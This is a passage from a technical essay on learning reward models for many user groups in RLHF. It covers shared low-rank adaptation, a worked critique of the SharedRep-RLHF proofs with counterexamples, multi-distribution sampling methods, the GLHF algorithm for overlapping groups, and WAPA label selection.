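All these savings assume that the features φ are fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, share structure among the changes that training makes inside a reward model. Their method, P-ShareLoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models with fewer trained parameters. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. In P-ShareLoRA, all users share one of the thin matrices and each user has their own version of the other.

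Each group's adjustment is now a matrix with d_2 columns instead of the linear model's single vector, so a common factor of rank K can restrict the adjustments even when there are only two groups. For a square d × d weight matrix, separate adaptations for two groups have 4dK parameters and shared ones have 3dK. With five groups, the figures are 10dK and 6dK. But each group's own part now has K d_2 parameters instead of K. With d_2 = 4,096, even K = 1 would leave far more unknowns than a group with 100 comparisons can determine, unless the starting model is already close to what the group wants.

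Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five annotators who had supplied the most comparisons and capping each one's share to balance the dataset. The method correctly predicted 66.9% of choices with GPT-J 6B and 74.7% with Llama-3 8B, against 66.1% and 73.3% for the best earlier methods. The gains are small, and because the test used balanced data from the most prolific annotators, the results are weak evidence for how the method would perform on small groups.

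### When the assumed structure is wrong

The theory of P-ShareLoRA is more informative here than its experiment, because it does not assume that the users' rewards really share a low-rank structure. Its bound on user u's loss contains the usual two terms and two more that additional comparisons do not reduce. One measures how much of all the users' preferences lies outside the best K shared directions. The other is

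$$b_u=\|\Delta\Theta_u-\Delta\Theta_u^{(K)}\|_F^2$$

where ΔΘ_u is the adjustment user u really needs and ΔΘ_u^{(K)} is its part in the best rank-K approximation for everybody. (A remark after the theorem says that the required sample grows as 1/ε for a target loss of ε. The square root in the theorem makes it 1/ε².)

The second term disappears from their bound on the average loss, because the first term already covers its average over users. But the average is the wrong measure for max-min fairness. In the linear example, suppose 49 groups use five traits, and the small group's θ_u has a component of 0.6 along those traits and 0.8 along a trait of its own. If the developer sets K = 5, the joint fit will use all five columns for the other groups, which supply 99% of the data, and will lose the small group's own trait. This adds 0.64 to the small group's squared error but only 0.013 to the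 average over the 50 groups.

Unlike sampling noise, this error also consistently makes the small group's preferences look like the majority's. Suppose a change in the policy increases the shared traits by one unit and reduces the small group's own trait by one unit. The group loses 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, but its learned reward rises by 0.6. Max-min training would then count the group as better off and could shift weight away from it.

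A shared model with the wrong structure can still be more accurate than a separate model when data are very scarce. With 100 comparisons from the small group, the shared model's total squared error is about 0.64 + 0.10 = 0.74, compared with 1 for a separate model. The separate model becomes more accurate once the group has about 140 comparisons, and only its error goes to zero with unlimited data.

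A developer could check for the problem by testing predictions for each group separately on held-out comparisons. If feature differences are normally distributed with unit variance, the small group's true reward would predict about 68% of its choices, and a reward that omits the group's own trait would predict about 60%. With 100 test comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss the difference. Adding a sixth column would remove the bias, but the small group would have to learn that column from its own 100 comparisons. A compromise is to write θ_u = B w_u + δ_u and penalise δ_u, which keeps the group's estimated reward close to the shared traits at first and lets it move away as the group's own comparisons accumulate.

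## The claim that separate reward models are provably suboptimal

In SharedRep-RLHF, Mukherjee and colleagues use the factorisation θ_u = B w_u from the previous section. They claim in their abstract that MaxMin-RLHF is "provably suboptimal in learning shared traits". They support this claim with an error bound for the shared model and a theorem that compares this model with separate reward models. Two further results give a rule for finding the worst-off group and a sufficient sample size for max-min training.

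All four proofs contain errors, and simple counterexamples refute the error bound and the rule. Readers can check the counterexamples and corrections below by hand, though they don't come from a published critique. A narrower version of the main claim is true and has a short proof.

### The joint estimator and its error bound

SharedRep-RLHF fits B and all the groups' weights at once, by maximum likelihood on the whole dataset:

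$$(\hat B,\hat w_1,\ldots,\hat w_U)=\arg\min_{B,\,w}\;-\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{U}\;\sum_{i\text{ from group }u}\log\sigma\big(\langle v_i,\,B w_u\rangle\big)$$

Here v_i is the winner's features minus the loser's. Each column of B has length at most B_max. In the reward model, all groups share B, a linear layer on top of a frozen network, and each group u has its own output unit, w_u. A comparison from group u involves B and w_u but no other group's weights.

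Lemma 3.3 in the preprint, whose numbering the following discussion uses, bounds the error for every group at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat B\hat w_u-Bw_u\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}+\lambda B_{\max}^2}$$

This is similar to the bound for separate models, but with N in place of N_u. The matrix Σ now averages over all groups' comparisons, so the norm is the root-mean-square error over all the pairs that any group compared. With λ = 1/N, as Mukherjee and colleagues set it for their asymptotic results, the bound falls to zero as the dataset grows, no matter which groups supply the new comparisons.

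In the earlier dataset, with 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about 0.10 for every group, ignoring constants. The small group with 100 comparisons had an error of about 1 with a separate model, and between 0.32 and 0.55 according to multi-task theory with five traits. Lemma 3.3 gives a smaller error than that theory because its bound does not depend on N_u or K.

### A group with no comparisons

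Suppose group u supplies no comparisons. Its weights then do not appear in the loss, so any ŵ_u fits the data equally well. Yet Lemma 3.3 implies that the group's error vanishes as the other groups supply more data.

Suppose there are two features, each of which is also a trait. One large group cares only about the first and another only about the second, so the developer can learn B perfectly. A third group has no comparisons, and its θ_u is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). These vectors are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.71 from one of them. If the large groups' feature differences have unit variance in every direction, the error in the lemma's norm equals the estimate's distance from the true θ_u. With a million comparisons, the bound is 0.0014 before constants, and it keeps shrinking as N grows, so no fixed constant can make it hold for every N.

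Requiring at least one comparison from each group wouldn't help. Suppose the third group compares one pair, whose feature difference is (1, −1). It prefers the first response 73% of the time if θ_u is (1, 0) and 27% of the time if θ_u is (0, 1). Any rule for telling these two cases apart from that comparison will be wrong at least 27% of the time in one of them. Lemma 3.3 allows failure with probability at most δ, which an analyst would normally set to about 5%.

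The absence of K from the bound leads to another contradiction. When K is at least U, the joint fit gives the same rewards as separate models, and Mukherjee and colleagues themselves describe MaxMin-RLHF as the special case of their framework in which the groups share no trait. Lemma 3.3 would therefore apply to separate models as well, and a group with 100 comparisons would get the accuracy of a group with 10,000. That is incompatible with Shah and colleagues' lower bound of order √(d/N_u). It would also defeat the paper's own claim, because separate models would already have the small error that is supposed to make sharing better. (The reported experiments all have two groups and K = 2 or 16, so they fall into this case.)

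### Where the proof merges the groups

The proof in Appendix B starts correctly. Write e_u for group u's error, B̂ŵ_u − Bw_u. The fitted rewards make the data at least as probable as the true rewards do, and the loss curves upwards by a known minimum amount. Together these facts give

$$\gamma\sum_{u}\frac{N_u}{N}\,\|e_u\|^2_{\Sigma_u}\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_u\langle g_u,e_u\rangle$$

where g_u is the sampling noise in group u's choices and Σ_u averages over that group's comparisons alone. Each group has its own error vector on both sides.

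In the next step, Mukherjee and colleagues add up the noise from all the groups and multiply the total by a single e_u. They do the same on the left, where the sum becomes γ‖e_u‖² in the pooled norm. This would be right if every group had the same error vector, as it would with a single pooled reward. Every comparison would then carry information about the same d numbers, which is how N comes to replace N_u. (The appendix also loses a square root in one line and a factor of γ in the last, but these slips are easy to repair.)

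If the error vectors stay separate, the same argument gives a bound on an average over groups. The noise can now act in about as many directions as the shared model has parameters, so up to constants and logarithms

$$\sum_u\frac{N_u}{N}\,\|e_u\|^2_{\Sigma_u}\;\lesssim\;\frac{K(d+U)}{\gamma^2N}$$

For 50 groups, five traits and 10,000 comparisons, again ignoring γ, the right-hand side is 0.075. The corresponding figure for separate models is Ud/N = 0.5, so sharing reduces the average squared error considerably.

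The average weights each group by its share of the data, so a small group can do very badly even when the average is low. A group with 1% of the comparisons could have a squared error of up to 0.075/0.01 = 7.5 without violating the bound, compared with about 1 under a separate model. Proving that this group benefits requires the further conditions of multi-task theory. The other groups must care about the same traits, and the small group must supply enough comparisons to determine its own K weights.

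### The supposed lasting advantage

Theorem 3.4 compares the two kinds of reward model for one group at a time. It leaves out the KL penalty and the minimum over groups, so it concerns the policy that each method would choose for group u alone. Both methods use pessimism. Let π̂_sh be the policy from the shared model and π̂_sep the one from the group's separate model. If they differ, then by the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

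$$J_u(\hat\pi_{\text{sh}})-J_u(\hat\pi_{\text{sep}})\;\ge\;\rho_{\min}\,\xi_u\;-\;2\,\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x[\kappa(x)]$$

ρ_min is the probability of the rarest prompt, η is the bound from Lemma 3.3, and κ measures how well the dataset covers the responses that π̂_sep chooses. As N grows, η falls to zero, which appears to leave the shared model with a permanent advantage of ρ_min ξ_u.

The constant ξ_u measures how easily responses can be distinguished by their rewards. For given reward weights, each prompt has a smallest reward gap between any two responses, and the largest of these gaps is taken over all prompts. ξ_u is the minimum of this largest gap over all the weights that the model allows. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that ξ_u is positive and call this "a very natural assumption".

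But the paper's model allows every matrix B whose columns have length at most B_max, including the zero matrix. With that matrix, every response has a reward of zero, so ξ_u is zero too. The assumption can therefore never hold, and the theorem's guaranteed advantage is never positive. Excluding only the zero matrix wouldn't fix this, because the remaining rewards can still be arbitrarily small, so the theorem needs a lower limit on the size of the rewards.

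Even with such a limit, the advantage would not come from sharing. The proof uses only the fact that the separate model's policy differs from the shared model's. If we swap the two methods and replace Lemma 3.3 with the valid bound for separate models, the same steps "prove" that separate models keep a permanent advantage over the shared one as N_u grows. Both conclusions can hold only if the two policies eventually coincide. They normally do, because both methods find the group's best policy given enough comparisons from the group and good coverage. The theorem's premise then fails.

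Two steps of the proof are also wrong in themselves. The first bases its constant on the largest reward separation on any prompt, but a valid constant would have to use the smallest. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, each with two responses. The responses differ in reward by 1 on the first prompt and by 0.001 on the second. If these are the only rewards in the class, ξ_u is 1 and the permanent advantage should be 0.5, but two policies that differ only on the second prompt have expected rewards 0.0005 apart.

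The other step concerns pessimism. Suppose two responses have estimated rewards of 1.0 and 1.2, and pessimistic deductions of 0.1 and 0.4. The first response then leads by 0.1, with 0.9 against 0.8. Under the weights least favourable to the first response, however, the second can still be worth 1.2, which makes the difference −0.3. Appendix C takes the absolute value, 0.3, as a lower bound on the lead of 0.1. It justifies this on the grounds that the lead is positive, but a positive number can have a negative lower bound.

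Even if all these problems were fixed, the theorem would be weak for language models. With 10,000 equally likely prompts, ρ_min is 0.0001. If ξ_u and κ are 1 and d is 100, the theorem guarantees an advantage only when N exceeds 40 billion comparisons, ignoring constants.

Poor coverage can remove even that guarantee. Mukherjee and colleagues describe κ as constant in the worst case, but their formula multiplies by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ + λI when it should divide. With that corrected, if the comparisons leave some direction uncovered and λ = 1/N, κ can grow in proportion to √N, which cancels the decrease in η.

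### Entropy and the worst-off group

The remaining results concern max-min training. Lemma 4.1 gives a way to identify the worst-off group under the max-min policy without first finding that policy. Let π*_u be the policy that would be best for group u alone. According to the lemma, the worst-off group is the one whose π*_u has the highest entropy, averaged over prompts. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible responses.

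Two small examples refute this. Both have one prompt, two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

| Example | Group | Rewards for the two responses | Entropy of the group's best policy | Expected reward under the max-min policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1, 0 | 0.692 | 0.07 |
| First | 2 | −1, −2 | 0.582 | −1.27 |
| Second | 1 | 0.64, −2.30 | 0.199 | −0.83 |
| Second | 2 | −2.30, 0.64 | 0.199 | −0.83 |
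| Second | 3 | 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first example, group 2 is worst off under every policy, because it never gets more than −1 and group 1 never gets less than 0, but group 1 has the higher entropy. More generally, adding a constant to a group's rewards can make it the best-off or worst-off group without changing its best policy, and therefore without changing the entropy. So no rule based on entropy alone can identify the group with the lowest expected reward.

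The proof of the explicit solution showed that group u's penalised reward on a prompt x is β log Z_u(x) − β KL(π‖π*_u), where Z_u is the normalising constant of the group's best policy. In Appendix D, Mukherjee and colleagues derive an equivalent expression and then drop the term with log Z_u. This is harmless with one group because the term doesn't depend on the policy, but it does depend on the group. In the first example, it is 0.05 for group 1 and −1.38 for group 2.

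Without this term, the objective minimises the largest alignment gap of any group. This is a form of regret, not the lemma's max-min objective, and the entropy rule fails here too.

The second example shows why. All three groups have log Z_u = 0, so dropping the term changes nothing. The max-min policy gives each response half the probability, which suits neither group 1 nor group 2. Group 3 is indifferent and loses nothing under any policy, yet it has the highest entropy. The error here is in the last step of Appendix D. Before that step, the worst-off group is the one whose best policy gives the lowest average log-probability to responses drawn from the max-min policy. The appendix instead averages over responses drawn from each group's own best policy, which selects the group with the highest entropy. With a uniform reference policy, high entropy indicates that a group hardly cares which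 response it gets.

### The price of the max-min objective

Theorem 4.2 gives a number of comparisons that should bring the learned policy within ε of the best max-min value. It is the larger of two quantities. The first is of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\,\Gamma(\pi^*)^2$$

where Γ(π*) measures how well the dataset covers the features of the max-min policy π*. The second is the term mentioned earlier for identifying the worst-off group, which grows roughly as 1/Δ_min⁴ as the entropy gap Δ_min shrinks. Mukherjee and colleagues call the second quantity "a price we pay for the MaxMin objective", and describe the additional comparisons as required.

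The theorem proves only that this many comparisons are sufficient. Showing that max-min training needs them would take a lower bound that applies to every method, and the paper doesn't contain one.

The sufficient number is also enormous. For the first example in the table, Δ_min is 0.11, and the formula multiplies the other factors by nearly six billion. (The exact expression contains a logarithmic factor that the summary 1/Δ_min⁴ omits. In this example it contributes a factor of about 1,000.)

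The earlier inequalities for pessimistic policies make the second quantity unnecessary. The algorithm subtracts ηΓ(π) from the lowest estimated reward of any group. If ηΓ(π) is at least as large as the error in every group's estimated value, the learned policy loses at most 2ηΓ(π*), and the first quantity is enough to reduce this loss to ε.

The longer argument in Appendix E splits the loss into a case where the algorithm identifies the worst-off group and a case where it doesn't, and uses the entropy rule to show that the second case cannot occur. It also evaluates the learned policy by the true reward of the group that looks worst off, which overstates the policy's max-min value if another group is in fact worse off.

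The first quantity depends on Lemma 3.3, so it is also wrong for small groups. In the dataset of 10,000 comparisons, η is about 0.10 for every group, but by multi-task theory the small group's error is at least 0.32. The deduction is therefore too small to guarantee that a policy's pessimistic score stays below its true value. A correct version would need a larger deduction for the small group, and pessimism would again tend to make groups with few comparisons look worst off.

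Mukherjee and colleagues present Theorem 4.2 as the first sample-size result for MaxMin-RLHF. Zhong and colleagues had already proved a sample-size result for a max-min objective in 2024, and theirs has no term for identifying the worst-off group.

### The conference version

Mukherjee and colleagues' paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, and its proceedings page lists no correction. The conference version renumbers the results as Lemma 2, Theorem 1, Lemma 3 and Theorem 2 but leaves their statements unchanged. It refers readers to the preprint for the proofs.

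Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that preference comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined in each group's reward, but argue that the linear form of the rewards restricts them enough to make comparing rewards between groups well defined. This is true for a fixed set of features, but equivalent ways of coding the same feature can lead to very different max-min policies, as the earlier example with long and short answers showed.

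Assuming the linear form does not fix the entropy rule either, because the first example in the table can be written in that form. It needs two features that each mark one of the responses, with θ_1 = (0.1, 0) and θ_2 = (−1, −2).

### A proof of a narrower claim

A simple class of problems is enough to prove that separate reward models can be statistically suboptimal when groups share structure. Suppose each group u has reward weights θ_u = s_u b, where b is the same for every group, each of its d entries is 1 or −1, and s_u is a number that can be negative. This fits the SharedRep-RLHF model with K = 2, because the columns of B can point along b and −b. Suppose also that the other groups have supplied enough comparisons for the developer to know b.

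The remaining group supplies N_u comparisons, with N_u much larger than d, and its feature differences have unit variance in every direction. The policy then chooses between two responses that differ by 1 in a single feature, drawn uniformly from the d features. There is no KL penalty, so the policy picks the response with the higher learned reward. A wrong choice lowers the true reward by |s_u| compared with the right one.

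A separate model has to estimate d weights. When choices are close to 50:50, each estimate has a standard error of 2/√N_u, and the policy chooses wrongly whenever noise reverses a weight's sign. The loss is greatest when |s_u| is about 1.5/√N_u, since mistakes are cheap at smaller values and rare at larger ones. At that point the average loss is about

$$\frac{0.34}{\sqrt{N_u}}$$

A shared model has to estimate only s_u, and all d features contribute information about it. The standard error is 2/√(dN_u), and the largest average loss is about

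$$\frac{0.34}{\sqrt{d\,N_u}}$$

With 100 features and 1,000 comparisons, the worst-case losses are about 0.011 and 0.001.

The ratio between them is √d, which grows without limit with the number of features. These are also losses in max-min value if the group is worst off under every policy. This happens, for example, when every response scores well above zero on the pattern b and the other groups have much larger positive multiples of it. Separate maximum-likelihood models are therefore statistically suboptimal for this class of problems.

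The example favours sharing because the developer knows the pattern in advance and the group's taste fits it exactly. When the developer has to learn B, the published result closest to a corrected Lemma 3.3 is the bound by Park and colleagues, which keeps a term of K/N_u for the group's own comparisons. Their algorithms also rely on pessimism in theory, but their experiments omit the pessimistic penalty.

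## Choosing how many comparisons to collect from each group

The results so far take the group sizes N_u as given. A developer who pays annotators can choose these sizes, either in advance or as the answers come in.

### Equal sampling

In the earlier example with N = 10,000 comparisons and d = 100 features, the group that supplied 1% of the data had an error √(d/N_u) of 1, and the other group had an error of 0.10. Recruiting in proportion to population produces this split when the small group makes up 1% of the population. With 5,000 comparisons from each group, both errors are √(100/5,000) = 0.14. Any other split leaves one group with fewer than 5,000 comparisons and an error above 0.14, so equal sampling minimises the larger error whatever the groups' shares of the population. The gain is smaller when the population splits 60 to 40, because proportional sampling already gives errors of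 0.13 and 0.16.

In the first case, the majority's error rises by 41% and the minority's falls by 86%. This is worse for a developer who wants the highest average reward across the population, because the earlier bound on the error in that average, the sum of the groups' errors weighted by population share, rises from 0.109 to 0.141. The split that minimises this sum makes N_u proportional to the group's share raised to the power ⅔. The small group then supplies 446 comparisons instead of 100, and the sum is 0.106, slightly below the original 0.109. So even a developer with no special concern for the minority should sample it at more than four times its share.

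Equal sampling is best only if the groups are equally hard to learn. If poor coverage doubles one group's error at any given sample size, that group should supply 8,000 of the 10,000 comparisons. A group that is clearly better off than the others needs far fewer comparisons, because its exact rewards don't affect the max-min policy. The developer usually can't tell which groups are harder to learn or clearly better off until some data has been collected.

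Recruitment can also be expensive. If each person makes one comparison, collecting 5,000 comparisons from a 1% group means screening about 500,000 people. Fifty members could make 100 comparisons each, but then the learned reward reflects the group's preferences only if those 50 people are typical of it.

### One predictor for many groups

With U groups and d features, equal sampling needs about dU/ε² comparisons to bring every group's error down to ε. For 50 groups, 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 500,000. Research on multi-distribution learning shows how to avoid multiplying the data requirement by U in a related problem. The goal there is one predictor, such as a single medical classifier for several hospitals, whose highest loss on any group is within ε of the lowest achievable. The learner can request labelled examples from any group at any time.

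In *Collaborative PAC Learning*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) began with an easy case, in which some classifier is right for everybody. Learning separately for each of U groups takes U times as many labeled examples as learning for one group. Their method takes about ln U times as many if each group may have its own classifier, and about (ln U)² times as many if all groups must use the same one. *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (2018) contains a simple version. In each round, the learner trains a classifier on a weighted mixture of the groups, tests it on every group, and doubles the weight of each group where it fails. About 5 log₂ U rounds are enough, or 30 for 50 groups. The final classifier takes a majority vote of the classifiers from all the rounds.

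Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, reduced the factor for a shared classifier to ln U and argued that no method could avoid it. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, found a small error in the proof of that lower bound, which Chen and colleagues confirmed. The method of Haghtalab and colleagues adds samples for each group instead of multiplying the total, and it works even if no predictor is right for everybody.

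### The game between learner and sampler

The method of Haghtalab and colleagues is a game. The learner chooses predictors to make the loss low, and the sampler chooses groups to make it high. For a finite set of predictors, it runs as follows:

1. Give all predictors equal weight, and all groups equal weight.
2. Draw one labelled example from every group, and keep these U examples for the next U rounds.
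3. In each round, pick a group at random according to the groups' weights and draw a new example from it. Multiply each predictor's weight by exp(−η × its loss on that example), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. In the same round, calculate the average loss of the weighted predictors on each group's stored example. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × that loss), and rescale.
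5. After U rounds, replace the stored examples and continue. At the end, average the predictors' weights over all rounds.

When the current predictors do badly on a group, its weight increases, so more of the later examples come from it. These weights play the same role as the dual weights λ_u in max-min training.

The costs add because the two players need different kinds of data. One labelled example gives the loss of every predictor, so the learner needs only one new example per round. The sampler needs an example from every group, but can use it to evaluate any later predictor. Spread over U rounds, its U examples also cost one per round. The learner needs about log|H|/ε² rounds, where |H| is the number of predictors, and the sampler needs about U log U/ε². The total is of the order of their sum, whereas a fresh set of U examples in every round would have multiplied the learner's cost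 by U. (Haghtalab and colleagues corrected a minor mistake in the lemma behind this count in 2023.)

For infinite sets of predictors, log|H| is replaced by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the predictors are. For linear classifiers through the origin, it equals the number of features, d. The 2022 method then needs an extra dU/ε examples to reduce the infinite set to a finite one. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) removed this term and reached the lower bound of order (d + U)/ε², up to logarithms. In the example with 50 groups, this reduces the bound from 65,000 examples to 15,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gives nearly the same bound, but its algorithm can take exponential time.

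Zhang and colleagues keep all earlier training examples and request more only when some group's weight has at least doubled. The number of training examples is then proportional to the sum, over groups, of the highest weight each group ever had. This sum could reach U if every group took a turn with most of the weight, but the weights change too slowly for that. A group needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to climb from a weight of ⅛ to ¼, at most eight groups can have a weight of ⅛ at once, and the game lasts only about log U/ε² rounds. So only a few groups ever reach a weight of ¼. A more careful version of this argument covers smaller weights. (The result is a random choice among predictors. A single deterministic predictor can require dU/ε² examples again.)

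The constants in the proofs are large. For 50 groups, log|H| = 100, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the conference version of the 2022 method specifies about 94 million examples. A standard calculation with Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 1.1 million are enough with equal sampling. The theory therefore shows how the number of examples grows, but not that adaptive sampling needs fewer examples than equal sampling for 50 groups.

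Adapting after every example is also impractical with human annotators, who usually work in batches. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that about √U batches are enough to keep the total number of examples within logarithmic factors of the optimum, or about seven batches for fifty groups. In the easier case where one predictor is right for everybody, using r batches takes roughly U^{1/r} times as many examples as a single group would need, though the exponent is known only up to a constant factor. Two or three batches can then provide most of the saving.

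When the data already exist, the sampler can only draw repeatedly from a fixed dataset. Haghtalab and colleagues tested such resampling on image and text classification. They compared it with a common method that draws equally from all groups and gives more weight to the losses of the worst-performing ones. Resampling had higher worst-group accuracy in seven of eight settings. On a dataset of celebrity photographs with standard training settings, its worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, against 41.7% for the common method. It did worse on a text dataset with training stopped early, at 43.1% against 77.7%. Drawing an example twice adds no information about a small group, so the gains come from more effective training.

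### What carries over to preferences

In multi-distribution learning, the groups share a predictor, but their data need not have anything in common. If two groups give opposite labels to everything, any predictor's error rates on the two groups average 50%, and the learner only has to find a predictor that makes them equal. The method saves data because it only has to find the best compromise, not the best predictor for each group. If the predictor receives the group label and has separate weights for each group, its dimension is dU, the bound becomes (dU + U)/ε², and the saving disappears.

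Max-min training also produces a single compromise policy for all groups. That policy depends on the groups' rewards only through the weighted sum Σλ_u θ_u, which has d entries however many groups there are. Suppose 50 groups have equal dual weights and supply 200 comparisons each. Each group's own reward estimate has an error of √(100/200) = 0.71, but the weighted sum has an error of only √(100/10,000) = 0.10 because the separate errors largely cancel. The developer also has to estimate each group's expected reward under the policy, but this is a single number with an error of about √(1/200) = 0.07 if coverage is good. Learning an accurate reward model for every group can therefore take much more data than finding the policy.

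However, the developer doesn't know the dual weights at the start. If one group turns out to be worst off under every policy, only its 200 comparisons matter, and the relevant error is 0.71. An adaptive developer could first collect 100 comparisons from each group, which uses half the budget, then identify the worst-off group and collect the remaining 5,000 from it. The error would then be √(100/5,100) = 0.14. The earlier lower bound of √(d/N_u) still holds, but the developer now chooses N_u after learning which group is worst off.

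The steps of the game carry over unevenly:

- *Weighting the groups.* A member of the group compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. When choices are close to 50:50, twice the probability of winning minus the probability of losing is approximately the group's gain over the reference policy. This works for gains or win rates, while absolute reward levels remain unknown.
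- *Updating the policy.* A comparison concerns only two responses, whereas a label gives the loss of every predictor. Linear rewards partly make up for this, because under the conditions given earlier the winner's features minus the loser's average to a multiple of θ_u, which can be used to score any policy.
- *Reusing the sampler's data.* A comparison with a response from an old policy gives little direct information about a policy that rarely produces that response. The sampler could instead ask one randomly chosen group per round and divide the result by the probability of choosing that group.

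With these changes, standard results for such games suggest that finding the max-min policy takes on the order of (d + U)/ε² comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors, even if the groups' rewards are unrelated. This is a sketch for favourable conditions, not a published theorem. It would fail if preferences were strong. When people choose the same response almost every time, a higher reward barely raises the win probability, so the method would underestimate how much groups with strong preferences stand to gain or lose.

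If the objective is preference loss and all groups share one reward function, the original game works unchanged, because every comparison can be used to compute the loss of every candidate reward function. But the sampler could keep sampling from whichever group answers most randomly.

### Groups that overlap

A developer who knows a user's groups at the time of answering can give different people different responses. This is easy when the groups are disjoint, but someone may be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert, and each of those groups may have a different favourite. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies this case for one prompt with m possible responses. Users arrive at random from the population, and each makes one comparison. The developer can choose which two responses to show but not whom to ask.

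The GLHF algorithm compares the learned policy with a challenger for each group, which is the fixed mixture of responses that the group's members would most often prefer to the policy's. The challenger's pairwise advantage is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. GLHF tries to bring this advantage close to zero or below for every group at once. Comparisons measure the advantage directly, so it doesn't require choosing a zero point or scale. Both the policy and the challengers must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy.

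GLHF keeps a mixture of responses and a weight for each group. When a user arrives, it forms a policy for them by taking the weighted average of their groups' mixtures. It draws one response from this policy and another uniformly from the remaining responses, and the user chooses between them. GLHF then shifts the mixture of each of the user's groups towards the winner. It raises a group's weight if the comparison suggests that the group's own mixture would have beaten the average. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

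With N comparisons and a group that makes up a share p_u of users, the advantage of any challenger in that group is, with high probability, at most

$$8\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)H}{N p_u}}+\frac{8(m-1)H}{N p_u}$$

H contains the KL limit and terms that grow with the logarithm of the number of groups. For N = 3,000, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, H is about 9.4. With 600 groups it is about 18.6, so a hundred times as many groups require only about twice the data. One comparison updates all the groups the user belongs to, and the logarithm appears because the guarantee must hold for all groups at once.

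The group's share has a much larger effect because only its own members give information about its preferences. If p_u falls from 10% to 1%, the algorithm needs ten times as many comparisons. For disjoint groups, the smallest share is at most 1/U, so the total grows at least as fast as U log U, rather than log U. Oversampling a small group would help that group but can distort the samples of groups that overlap with it. If the developer recruits extra coffee experts, the sample of people over 60 will contain too many experts unless the algorithm corrects for this.

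The guarantee is weak for small samples. With four responses and H = 9.4, a group must supply more than about 2,200 comparisons before the guarantee falls below 1, the highest possible advantage.

To translate advantage into welfare, Brodkey and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone answers equally consistently. They measure distortion, the welfare of the best fixed mixture for a group divided by the welfare the group actually gets. If b is the difference in log-odds between a response worth 1 and a response worth 0, the bound on distortion approaches

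$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1}$$

with unlimited data. This is 1.08 for b = 1 and 2.07 for b = 4. No method can guarantee less from one comparison per person if group membership says nothing about preferences. The bound is worse for consistent people because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the distortion approaches 1.

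The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate comparisons. Across six overlapping groups, the average distortion of the worst group was 1.08, compared with 1.12 for an untrained policy that picks each coffee with equal probability and 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a single policy that no other policy beats in comparisons across the whole population. The population-wide methods raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than the untrained policy did. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, so the gains may be smaller for groups that a developer picks in advance.

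GLHF compares each group with its own best fixed mixture, so unlike a max-min method, it can't neglect a group merely because another has a larger loss. It can meet this standard for groups with opposite preferences only because it can give them different responses.

### Choosing which comparisons people label

*Who Should We Listen to More?* studies a budget for correcting AI-generated labels. An AI model predicts each person's choices from a profile, and the developer pays for human answers to 20% of the comparisons. A person's utility is one minus the average squared error of their labels, so it measures how accurately the training data represent them.

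The method, WAPA, averages three other AI models' predictions of the same choices to estimate the error in each label. It then repeatedly selects the comparison whose correction would raise estimated welfare most. The factor γ gives extra weight to a chosen target group. The further the exponent ρ falls below 1, the more weight the method gives to people with inaccurate labels.

In a simulation with synthetic people from Africa, average label utility was 81.9% without human answers, 85.5% with a random fifth of them, and 90.4% when WAPA chose which answers to collect under equal weights. For the tenth of people with the least accurate labels, the figures were 77.1%, 81.8% and 87.5%. Across the four main datasets, setting γ to 2 raised the target group's utility by 9 to 10 points, and more than a third of the budget went to that group, which made up a tenth of the population. Without a target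 group, lowering the exponent ρ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by at most 0.29 points, possibly because WAPA already selects the least accurate labels.

The differences shrink after training. Policies trained on WAPA's labels achieved 75–86% of the average gain that fully correct labels would have produced, but they led the strongest competing method by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. In a separate comparison on two datasets, four combinations of γ and ρ differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure for people in the training data. In these experiments, identifying incorrect labels mattered more than deciding whose labels to favour.

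WAPA could still miss a group whose preferences all the AI models mispredict in the same way. Suppose the original model and the other three all predict that someone prefers a response with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.1. WAPA would estimate a squared error of 0.09 when the real one is 0.73, and would therefore direct human answers elsewhere. Accurate labels also don't ensure that a policy serves someone well, because a single policy may have to compromise between people even when their preferences are known perfectly.

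### Several known rewards

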